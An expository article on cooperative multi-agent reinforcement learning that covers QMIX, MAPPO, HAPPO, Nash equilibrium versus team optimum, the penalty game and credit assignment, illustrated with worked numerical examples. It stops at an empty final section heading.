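# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with a shared reward: QMIX, MAPPO, HAPPO and Nash equilibrium

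## What it means to train a team on one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. They may compete, but in the cooperative case they all receive the same reward, which game theorists call a common-payoff game. Robot swarms, autonomous cars and traffic signals are typical applications.

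Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but coordinating is still difficult because the reward that follows one agent's action also depends on what all the others did. QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO are leading methods for training such agents. All three build on a common model and on learning rules first developed for single agents.

### The cooperative Markov game

The model is the cooperative Markov game, a common-payoff game that runs over many time steps. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

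- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$, which gives a single number to the whole team;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state;
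- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one.

Two warehouse robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy shelf. Each can lift or wait. If both lift, the shelf moves, the team receives 10 and the task ends. If exactly one lifts, the shelf tips, the team receives −1 and the robots try again from the same position. If both wait, the team receives 0 and nothing changes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8.

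An agent's policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The agents draw their actions independently, so the joint policy is a product:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

The product form restricts the joint behavior a team can produce. If two robots each lift independently with probability 1/2, then half the time one lifts while the other waits. No pair of independent policies can make them both lift half the time and both wait the other half, so they would need a shared signal to do this.

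Four quantities measure how well a joint policy does. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the team starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The joint action value $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the same expectation when the team first takes the joint action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

$$A_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s),$$

and measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. The return $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum from the starting states, and it is the number that the whole team tries to maximise.

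Suppose each robot lifts with probability 1/2. With probability 1/4 both lift, with probability 1/2 exactly one does, and with probability 1/4 both wait, so

$$V = \tfrac14 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12(-1 + 0.8V) + \tfrac14(0.8V),$$

which gives $V = 5$. The other values follow.

| Joint action | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| Exactly one lifts | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Both wait | 0 | 4 | −1 |

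The advantages average to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the joint actions, as they do under any policy. Each advantage measures the two robots' joint action, so working out how much each agent's action contributed is a separate problem, called credit assignment.

### Learning rules for a single agent

Q-learning works through values. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ for each action in each state, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes picks at random in order to explore. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state:

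$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s', b),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $y$ is the target and $b$ runs over the actions available in the next state $s'$. Treat the two robots for a moment as one agent with four joint actions. If the estimate for a lone lift is 3 and the estimate for lifting together is 10, a lone lift produces the target −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 3 to 3.4. The target exceeds the 3 in the table because Q-learning estimates the value of acting as well as possible from the next step on, whatever the agent currently does. For a single agent that observes the full state, the estimates provably converge under minor assumptions, such as proper exploration and a shrinking learning rate, as Amato (2026) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative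 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which learns from a store of past steps (the replay buffer).

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network, the gradient of the return is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ A_\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right].$$

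A step along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The agent doesn't know the true advantage, so most methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$, and use $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ as a one-step estimate of the advantage. In the warehouse, an accurate critic gives 10 − 5 = 5 for a joint lift and −1 + 4 − 5 = −2 for a lone one, which matches the table. Subtracting a baseline such as $V$ from the return is meant to make the gradient estimates less noisy, and Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

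A gradient of this kind is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so strictly the agent should discard the data after one update. That is wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a way to take several updates from the same batch, and their method, PPO, is the basis of both MAPPO and HAPPO. It uses the probability ratio

$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

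which equals 1 before the first update, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big( \rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A \big),$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the ends of the interval and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

Suppose an agent took an action that had probability 0.5 and an advantage of +5. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 6. Raising it to 0.7 makes the unclipped product 7, but the minimum stays at 6, so going past 0.6 doesn't increase the term for this sample. If the advantage is −2 instead, lowering the probability below 0.4 likewise brings no further gain. The minimum keeps the full penalty when the probability changes in the wrong direction. If the probability of that bad action rises to 0.7, the unclipped product of −2.8 is lower than the clipped −2.4, so the term is −2.8.

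Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative only because it did far worse than random on one task. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the interval, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, but the ratio can still end up outside, for instance because updates for other states change the same network. Clipping therefore does not strictly limit how far the policy moves, and guarantees that depend on small policy changes do not automatically apply to PPO.

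### From one agent to a team

The most direct way to train a team is central learning, which treats the team as one large agent whose actions are the joint actions of its members. With a shared reward, an algorithm that finds the best policy for a single agent will, in principle, also find the best central policy for the team. If every agent observes the full state, each can carry a copy of that policy and execute its own part.

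A central controller must choose among joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have only 50 individual actions but $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and an eleventh agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, which Albrecht and colleagues already consider too many for most standard single-agent algorithms to handle easily. Central control also requires gathering all the observations and sending out all the commands in time, which is unrealistic for cars in traffic. When agents observe only part of the state, it may be impossible to split the central policy into individual ones.

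Independent learning avoids both problems. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The transition probabilities that agent $i$ then experiences are

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(a^j \mid s),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The other agents' policies appear inside the formula, and those policies change as the others learn. If the second robot lifts with probability $p$, a lift by the first succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $11p - 1$ on average at that step. At $p = 0.5$ that is 4.5. If the second robot has become wary after a run of tipped shelves and now lifts with probability 0.05, the same action earns −0.45, although nothing about the shelf has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It also spoils the replay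 buffer, since old experience describes teammates who no longer behave that way.

Single-agent Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee under these conditions, and Amato says it is an open question which assumptions would restore it. Independent policy gradient methods still converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions. In practice, independent learning often works well. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central Q-learning on a grid where two robots had to collect two items, one that either robot could collect alone and one that required both. The independent learners were faster because each explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36. Both methods eventually found the optimal 13-step solution. However, with only two agents, each independent learner had to adapt to just one teammate whose policy was changing.

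Most current methods adopt a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state and every agent's observations, actions and policy. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Amato traces the idea to planning research and to the team decision theory of the 1950s, and says that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

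The two dominant families of methods are value-based and policy gradient. Value-based methods learn one joint value composed of individual values, and each agent keeps its own part for use after training. Policy gradient methods train a critic on global information, use it to update the individual policies, and discard it after training. The benefit of this global information is less clear than the popularity of the approach suggests. Amato reports that centralised critics are in theory equivalent to decentralised ones under mild assumptions, often perform about the same, and sometimes perform worse. The details of each method therefore affect the outcome of learning more than whether the training is centralised.

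### Three methods and one question

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) is a value-based method. It gives each agent its own value network and combines the outputs into a joint value through a function that never decreases when an individual value rises. Each agent can then pick the action with the highest value in its own network, and these actions together maximise the learned joint value.

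MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is a policy gradient method. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) kept PPO nearly unchanged, gave the critic global information during training, and said they were not trying to propose a new algorithm. All agents update at once from the same data, and agents of the same kind normally share one policy network.

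*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAPPO, or heterogeneous-agent PPO, in which the agents update one after another and each takes account of the changes that earlier agents have made. The agents need not share a network, and the method requires no assumption about how the joint value splits into individual values.

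All three methods aim to raise the team's return, but they may stop at different kinds of joint policy. Suppose both warehouse robots have learned always to wait. Their return is 0, and lifting alone would lower it by 1, so neither robot can do better by changing only its own policy. This joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though lifting together would earn 10. A method could stop at an equilibrium like this one, at the best joint policy available to the team, or at a joint policy that is not an equilibrium.

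## Nash equilibrium and team optimum

Two robots that always wait are at a Nash equilibrium but not at a team optimum. The two definitions differ in which alternatives a joint policy has to match or beat. A joint policy $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J(\pi_*) \ge J(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi^i,$$

where $\pi_*^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. It is a team optimum if $J(\pi_*) \ge J(\pi)$ for every joint policy $\pi$. The equilibrium condition covers only unilateral deviations, in which one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs. A policy that earns the highest return against fixed teammates is a best response, so in a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response to the rest.

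Equilibria come in several kinds:

- In a strict equilibrium, every unilateral deviation lowers the return.
- In a weak equilibrium, at least one unilateral deviation leaves the return unchanged.
- In a mixed equilibrium, at least one agent randomises. A mixed equilibrium is always weak, because an agent that randomises between two actions could drop either of them at no cost. If no agent randomises, the equilibrium is deterministic.
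- In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no unilateral deviation raises the return by more than ε.

An ε-Nash equilibrium can be far from any exact one. The following example is from Albrecht and colleagues, slightly changed so that both agents receive the same payoff. Two agents have two actions each. The team receives 100 if both choose their first action, 0 if only agent 1 does, 2 if only agent 2 does, and 1 if neither does. When neither does, agent 1 would lose by switching and agent 2 would gain 1, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1. The only exact equilibrium earns 100, and the example would still hold if that payoff were a million. Conversely, a joint policy whose return is within ε of the team optimum is always an ε-Nash equilibrium, since no deviation can earn more than the optimum.

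### Every team optimum is an equilibrium

Let $\pi_*$ be a team optimum, and suppose agent $i$ deviates to another policy $\pi^i$. The resulting joint policy $(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i})$ cannot have a higher return than $\pi_*$, because no joint policy does. This holds for every agent and every deviation, so $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues credit this observation to a 1972 book by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, and call it obvious. The argument requires that the set of joint policies over which $\pi_*$ is best include the deviations. If training forces all agents to use one policy, a deviation by one agent falls outside that set, and the case needs a separate argument.

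When every agent observes the full state and there are finitely many states and actions, at least one team optimum is deterministic. A central controller is a single agent in a Markov decision process, the one-agent version of a Markov game. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always picks the same action in the same state. For the controller, that action is a joint action $a_*(s)$, and each agent can play its own component of it.

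The agents need no shared signal to match the highest return a central controller could achieve. A controller could randomise over joint actions in a correlated way, which independent agents cannot do, but randomising only averages the values of several joint actions, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it.

In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) prove without using a controller that a deterministic equilibrium exists. They start from any optimum and replace the agents' policies, one at a time, with deterministic best responses. The return starts at its maximum and a best response cannot lower it, so it stays there. Their proof also covers games in which the agents' rewards differ, as long as a single function tracks what each agent gains or loses by deviating.

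If there are several optima, the agents still have to settle on the same one. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game with a shared reward of 10 if two agents choose the same action and 0 if they do not. If each agent chose by tossing a coin, the average reward would be 5. In 100 trials, Q-learners that ignored each other coordinated quickly and reached each of the two optima about half the time.

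### The penalty game

An equilibrium need not be a team optimum. In the penalty game, two agents each choose once among three actions and receive the following payoff.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities with which the agents choose action 1. Both choose it with probability $p_1 p_2$, and exactly one does with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$, so

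$$J = 8p_1p_2 - 12\,[\,p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\,] = 32p_1p_2 - 12p_1 - 12p_2.$$

If agent 1 raises $p_1$, the return changes at the rate $32p_2 - 12$, so agent 1 prefers action 1 only when agent 2 plays it with probability greater than 3/8. The same holds for agent 2 with the roles reversed.

| Partner's probability of action 1 | Action 1 earns | Action 2 or 3 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
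| 1/3 | −5.33 | −4 |
| 3/8 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1/2 | −2 | −6 |
| 1 | 8 | −12 |

Comparing $p_2$ with the threshold of 3/8 gives all the equilibria. If $p_2$ is above 3/8, agent 1's best response is $p_1 = 1$, to which agent 2's best response is $p_2 = 1$. This equilibrium has a return of 8 and is strict, since deviating alone lowers the return by 20. If $p_2$ is below 3/8, agent 1's best response is $p_1 = 0$, to which agent 2's best response is $p_2 = 0$. The agents may then divide their choices between actions 2 and 3 in any way, which gives a family of weak equilibria with a return of 0. If $p_2$ is exactly 3/8, agent 1 is indifferent, but agent 2 will randomise only if $p_1$ is also 3/8. The return at this mixed equilibrium is 32 × 9/64 − 9 = −4.5. It would rise to 0 if both agents avoided action 1, but neither agent can raise it alone.

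The gap between an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. If any positive number $M$ replaces the 8, the equilibria worth 0 remain, because an agent that switches to action 1 alone still receives −12. Raising only $M$ makes the optimum easier to find, because the threshold, $12/(M+24)$, falls. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000, however, widens the gap to 8,000 and leaves the threshold at 3/8.

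### Relative overgeneralisation

Untrained agents often choose at random. Against a partner who plays each of the three actions with probability 1/3, action 1 earns −5.33 on average and the other actions earn −4. Each agent therefore learns to avoid action 1, and the less often one agent plays it, the worse it becomes for the other. Suppose the agents adjust $p_1$ and $p_2$, their probabilities of playing action 1, in small steps proportional to $32p_2 - 12$ and $32p_1 - 12$ respectively. The sum $p_1 + p_2$ grows if it starts above 3/4 and shrinks if it starts below. Uniform play gives a sum of 2/3, so the agents move toward the equilibrium with reward 0.

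*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) traces the name for this problem, relative overgeneralisation, to Wiegand (2004). According to *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018), it occurs when agents prefer a suboptimal equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary partner actions. The agent judges action 1 by an average over everything the partner might do, although at the optimum the partner would take only one action.

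Whether this happens depends on the size of the penalty. With a prize $M$ and a penalty of $k$, the threshold is $k/(M+2k)$, which stays below 1/2 however large the penalty is. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a game of the same shape with payoffs of 3 and −6, so the threshold is 2/5. Against a partner that chooses uniformly among three actions, action 1 looks worse than the others exactly when the penalty is larger than the prize.

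Claus and Boutilier introduced an earlier penalty game with different rewards. Both agents receive 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, 2 if they both choose the second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other combinations give 0. If an agent's partner chooses uniformly at random, the second action has the highest expected reward once the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 100, they considered it virtually certain that learners would end up at the equilibrium with reward 2. As the penalty shrank towards 0, more of their 100 trials ended at an optimum.

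Some of their agents observed their partner's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. These agents could tell that the equilibrium worth 2 was not the best available, but they weighted the values by how often the partner had played each action, and the same pattern appeared. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* reports that recent multi-agent policy gradient methods do very well on popular benchmarks but still converge to poor local optima in simple matrix games.

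### Checking an equilibrium in a Markov game

In a game with many states, a deviating agent can change its actions in any combination of them. Fortunately there is no need to try every combination. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, in which its teammates are part of an environment that no longer changes. The value of an action to agent $i$ is the joint action value averaged over what the teammates do:

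$$Q^i_\pi(s, a^i) = \mathbb{E}_{a^{-i} \sim \pi^{-i}}\left[ Q_\pi(s, a^i, a^{-i}) \right].$$

The joint policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state exactly when

$$Q^i_\pi(s, a^i) \le V_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and action } a^i.$$

This condition means that no agent gains by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. If an agent could gain this way, it would also gain by always taking that action in that state, and $\pi$ would not be an equilibrium. If no agent can, $V_\pi(s)$ equals the largest $Q^i_\pi(s, a^i)$ in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation of agent $i$'s decision problem, and its only solution is the highest value the agent can achieve. An agent deviating alone therefore cannot gain from longer or more complex deviations either.

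If the warehouse robots always wait, $V$ is 0 and lifting alone is worth −1, so the condition holds. If each robot lifts with probability 1/2, $V$ is 5, but lifting is worth (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. Either robot could gain by lifting more often, so the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

Ten agents with five actions each require 50 such comparisons per state, although they have almost ten million joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues describe an equivalent test that solves a single-agent problem for each agent, for example with reinforcement learning, and compares the resulting return with the agent's current return. The check can also be approximate, because if no one-step deviation gains more than $\delta$ in any state, a permanent deviation gains at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $5\delta$ for the warehouse.

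Leonardos and colleagues require the equilibrium condition to hold in every state, while Zhong and colleagues require it only for the overall return $J$. The two definitions are equivalent if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, as Zhong and colleagues assume. An agent has a best response that is optimal in all states at once, so if it could gain in any state, switching to that response would raise $J$. Without the assumption, agents could act badly in states they never reach and still satisfy the condition on $J$.

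### Local optima and joint deviations

Policy gradient methods search for a local optimum of $J$, a joint policy that no small change improves, even if several agents change together. In a game with a single decision, every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. The return is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so if a large unilateral deviation raised it, a small step in the same direction would too. The return of a Markov game is not linear in this way, but Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every state can be a starting state, a joint policy at which the gradient offers no improvement is still a Nash equilibrium. These arguments require policies that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. In general, an agent at a local optimum may still have a better policy further away, as Emmons and colleagues point out.

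A Nash equilibrium, on the other hand, need not be a local optimum. The return of the penalty game can also be written as

$$J = 32\left(p_1 - \tfrac38\right)\left(p_2 - \tfrac38\right) - 4.5.$$

At the mixed equilibrium both brackets are 0, so a change by one agent alone does not affect the return. If both agents move to 1/2, or both to 1/4, the return rises to −4. If one moves to 1/2 and the other to 1/4, it falls to −5. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, so small joint changes can improve the return.

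The equilibria worth 0 are harder to leave. If each agent starts to play action 1 with probability $q$, the return is $32q^2 - 24q$. For small $q$, the linear loss outweighs the quadratic gain, so the return falls to −4.5 at $q = 3/8$ and gets back to 0 only at $q = 3/4$.

| Equilibrium of the penalty game | Return | Strict | Local optimum | Team optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose action 1 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
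| Neither ever chooses action 1 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| Each chooses action 1 with probability 3/8 | −4.5 | no | no | no |

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a harsher example. Two agents receive 10, 5 or 1 if they match on their first, second or third action, and −30 if they fail to match. All three matches are local optima. If both agents start at the match worth 5 and shift probability to the first action at the same pace, the return does not rise above 5 until each has shifted more than 14/15 of its probability. Ye and colleagues prove that in some tasks multi-agent policy gradient methods with small learning rates converge to a suboptimal joint policy from a whole region of starting points.

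Only a team optimum withstands every joint deviation, because the agents can reach any other joint policy if they all change together. An equilibrium may withstand deviations by large groups and still be suboptimal. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots receive 1 if all of them play action $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays $b$ and the other nine play $c$, and 0 otherwise. When all play $a$, no group of nine or fewer can improve the result, but all ten together can. The team's reward at this equilibrium is only slightly below the optimum, whereas in the penalty game the team misses the entire possible gain.

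### From team theory to multi-agent learning

Economists made this distinction before anyone trained agents by reinforcement learning. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) and *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) began a theory of organisations whose members share a goal but may have different information. Varaiya (1972) surveys that literature in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* and calls a set of decision rules "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member can raise the team's expected utility by changing only their own rule. Later authors usually write "person-by-person optimal". With a shared payoff, this condition is the same as Nash equilibrium.

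Team theorists also asked when the condition is enough to guarantee a global optimum. Radner's theorem, which *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates, shows that decision rules satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum are globally optimal if payoffs are concave and differentiable in the members' decisions and some technical conditions hold. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves a related result for Nash equilibria with convex costs.

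Concavity and differentiability are both needed. Suppose two people lift a table and the payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave but not differentiable where the two ends are level. Leaving the table on the floor is an equilibrium, since one person lifting alone does not raise the lower end. The return of the penalty game is differentiable, but the product $p_1p_2$ makes it saddle-shaped rather than concave. The probabilities of independent policies always multiply in this way, so Radner's theorem seldom helps in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

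Craig Boutilier brought the shared-payoff model into artificial intelligence in 1996 with the multi-agent Markov decision process, a cooperative Markov game with full observation. Claus and Boutilier then asked which equilibrium learning agents would reach. They argued informally that in repeated one-shot games, the probability that Q-learners play a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1, provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agents keep exploring, but less over time. They stressed that this equilibrium is not guaranteed to be optimal.

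### Whether equilibrium is too weak a goal

Nash equilibrium makes most sense for players who decide separately and may have opposing interests. But when a team trains in one simulator, its designer can change all the policies at once, so it seems odd to call a joint policy a solution if two agents could both do better by changing their policies together. In the penalty game, a joint policy can be a Nash equilibrium with a return of 0, or even −4.5, when a return of 8 is available.

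The usual defence of settling for a Nash equilibrium is that the team optimum takes too much computation to find. Emmons and colleagues note that finding it takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents and the number of successive decisions. Searching the whole table is infeasible beyond small games, so practical methods improve a joint policy step by step. Such a method can establish that no agent would do better by changing only its own policy, since this requires solving only one single-agent problem per agent. Leonardos and colleagues show that if all agents follow exact gradients, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With gradients estimated from samples, the bound grows to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Neither bound determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

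This defence explains why convergence guarantees usually establish only that a method reaches a Nash equilibrium, but it does not make a poor equilibrium a good result. The equilibrium condition is most useful as a minimum requirement, because if a joint policy fails it, at least one agent could raise the team's return by changing only its own policy. The return at an equilibrium may still be arbitrarily far below the optimum, and some methods use extra computation to look for a better equilibrium.

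## Credit assignment: estimating each agent's contribution

Checking for a Nash equilibrium requires knowing how much each agent's own actions are worth. A learning agent has to estimate this from a reward that the whole team produced, which is the problem of credit assignment. The quantity to estimate is the agent's own advantage,

$$A^i_\pi(s, a^i) = Q^i_\pi(s, a^i) - V_\pi(s).$$

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent has an action with a positive advantage in any state, given the other agents' policies. A method that estimates these advantages inaccurately may therefore stop before it reaches an equilibrium, or move away from one.

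### The lazy agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents with one central learner and found joint policies in which one agent did the work while the other stayed idle. They call the idle one a "lazy agent" and explain the cause using a two-player soccer team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots have worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

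The weaker player's credit is accurate here, since its shots do lower the expected score, but it stops practising before its shots become useful. Independent learners, however, assign credit wrongly. An agent that cannot see its teammate score still receives the reward and attributes it to whatever it was doing itself. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards.

Credit assignment is separate from coordination, the problem of choosing actions that fit together. In Claus and Boutilier's game, both agents receive a reward of 10 if their actions match. If an agent's partner chooses between the two actions with equal probability, each action has an expected reward of 5 for that agent. Knowing these values doesn't help the agents settle on the same action. Zhong and colleagues note that even when an agent knows how to improve, its change may conflict with those its teammates make at the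 same time.

Another problem, which single agents also face, is determining which earlier steps earned a reward that arrives at the end of an episode. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles credit across time and agents together by dividing the episode's reward among the time steps, then dividing each step's share among the agents. If the team earns 10, a step has weight 0.3 and an agent has weight 0.5 at that step, the agent receives 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for it.

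### Four answers on one payoff table

According to *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), most methods either split the joint value among the agents or average over one agent's contribution. A simpler option is to give every agent the full team advantage. The penalty game pays 8 if both agents choose action 1, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. It is small enough to compute each agent's credit under all three approaches.

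Suppose each agent plays action 1 with probability 1/2 and each of the other two actions with probability 1/4. The expected payoff is −4. Against such a partner, action 1 yields −2 on average and the other actions yield −6, so an agent's advantage is +2 for action 1 and −2 for the others.

**The shared advantage** gives each agent the same joint advantage, $A_\pi(s,a)$. If agent 1 plays action 1 and agent 2 doesn't, both receive an advantage of −12 − (−4) = −8.

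**Difference rewards** compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c^i$:

$$D^i = r(s, a) - r(s, (a^{-i}, c^i)).$$

If both agents play action 1 and the default is action 2, agent 1's credit is 8 − (−12) = 20. The subtracted term does not depend on agent 1's actual action, so any change by agent 1 that raises $D^1$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999) explains that the subtraction helps by removing some of the noise that other agents' activity creates. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls how strongly an agent's credit depends on its own action alone "learnability".

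The formula needs the reward the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action instead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that getting this reward typically takes an extra simulation for each agent, and that it is often unclear which default action to choose. The formula also compares only immediate rewards, so it misses any effect an action has on later states.

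**The counterfactual baseline** replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* had already described this comparison under the name "aristocrat utility". Foerster and colleagues built it into their method, COMA, using a learned critic in place of simulations:

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, (a^{-i}, b)).$$

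If agent 2 plays action 1, agent 1's baseline is (8 − 12)/2 = −2. If agent 1 also plays action 1, its credit is 8 − (−2) = 10. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions. In the penalty game, this takes three outputs instead of nine, and the reduction grows exponentially with the number of agents.

**Value splitting** learns an individual value for each agent's actions. Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, fits the sum of these values to the joint value:

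$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(s, a^i).$$

The team's reward trains only the sum of the agents' values, and each agent's share is learned in fitting that sum. In a task called Fetch, two agents carried items to a drop point, and the team earned 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The value of the agent about to deliver rose just before the reward arrived, although both agents received that reward. In a version of Fetch with a single corridor, one agent still became lazy despite this splitting, unless the two shared network weights.

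The table shows agent 1's credit under each method. The last two columns average over agent 2's action.

| Credit for agent 1 | Both play action 1 | Only agent 1 does | Only agent 2 does | Neither does | Average, action 1 | Average, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | +12 | −8 | −8 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| Difference reward, default action 2 | +20 | −12 | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
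| Difference reward, default action 1 | 0 | 0 | −20 | +12 | 0 | −4 |
| Counterfactual baseline | +10 | −6 | −10 | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| Value splitting | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Single samples get very different credit, but on average every method puts action 1 ahead by exactly 4. The counterfactual baseline, like $V$, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Foerster and colleagues prove this using only the fact that the baseline $b$ does not depend on agent $i$'s action:

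$$\sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A better baseline therefore makes learning less noisy but does not change the result of following exact gradients. If both agents played all three actions equally often, every method in the table would favour actions 2 and 3 on average, and the agents would still move towards the equilibrium worth 0.

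Less noise can still help in practice. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent per unit. They compared it with a version that subtracted $V$ instead of the counterfactual baseline. COMA had the higher average win rate in every battle, with 87% versus 83%, 81% versus 71%, 82% versus 76% and 47% versus 39%. The confidence intervals overlapped in all but the third battle, so the evidence for the baseline is consistent but not strong.

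### What a sum of individual values learns

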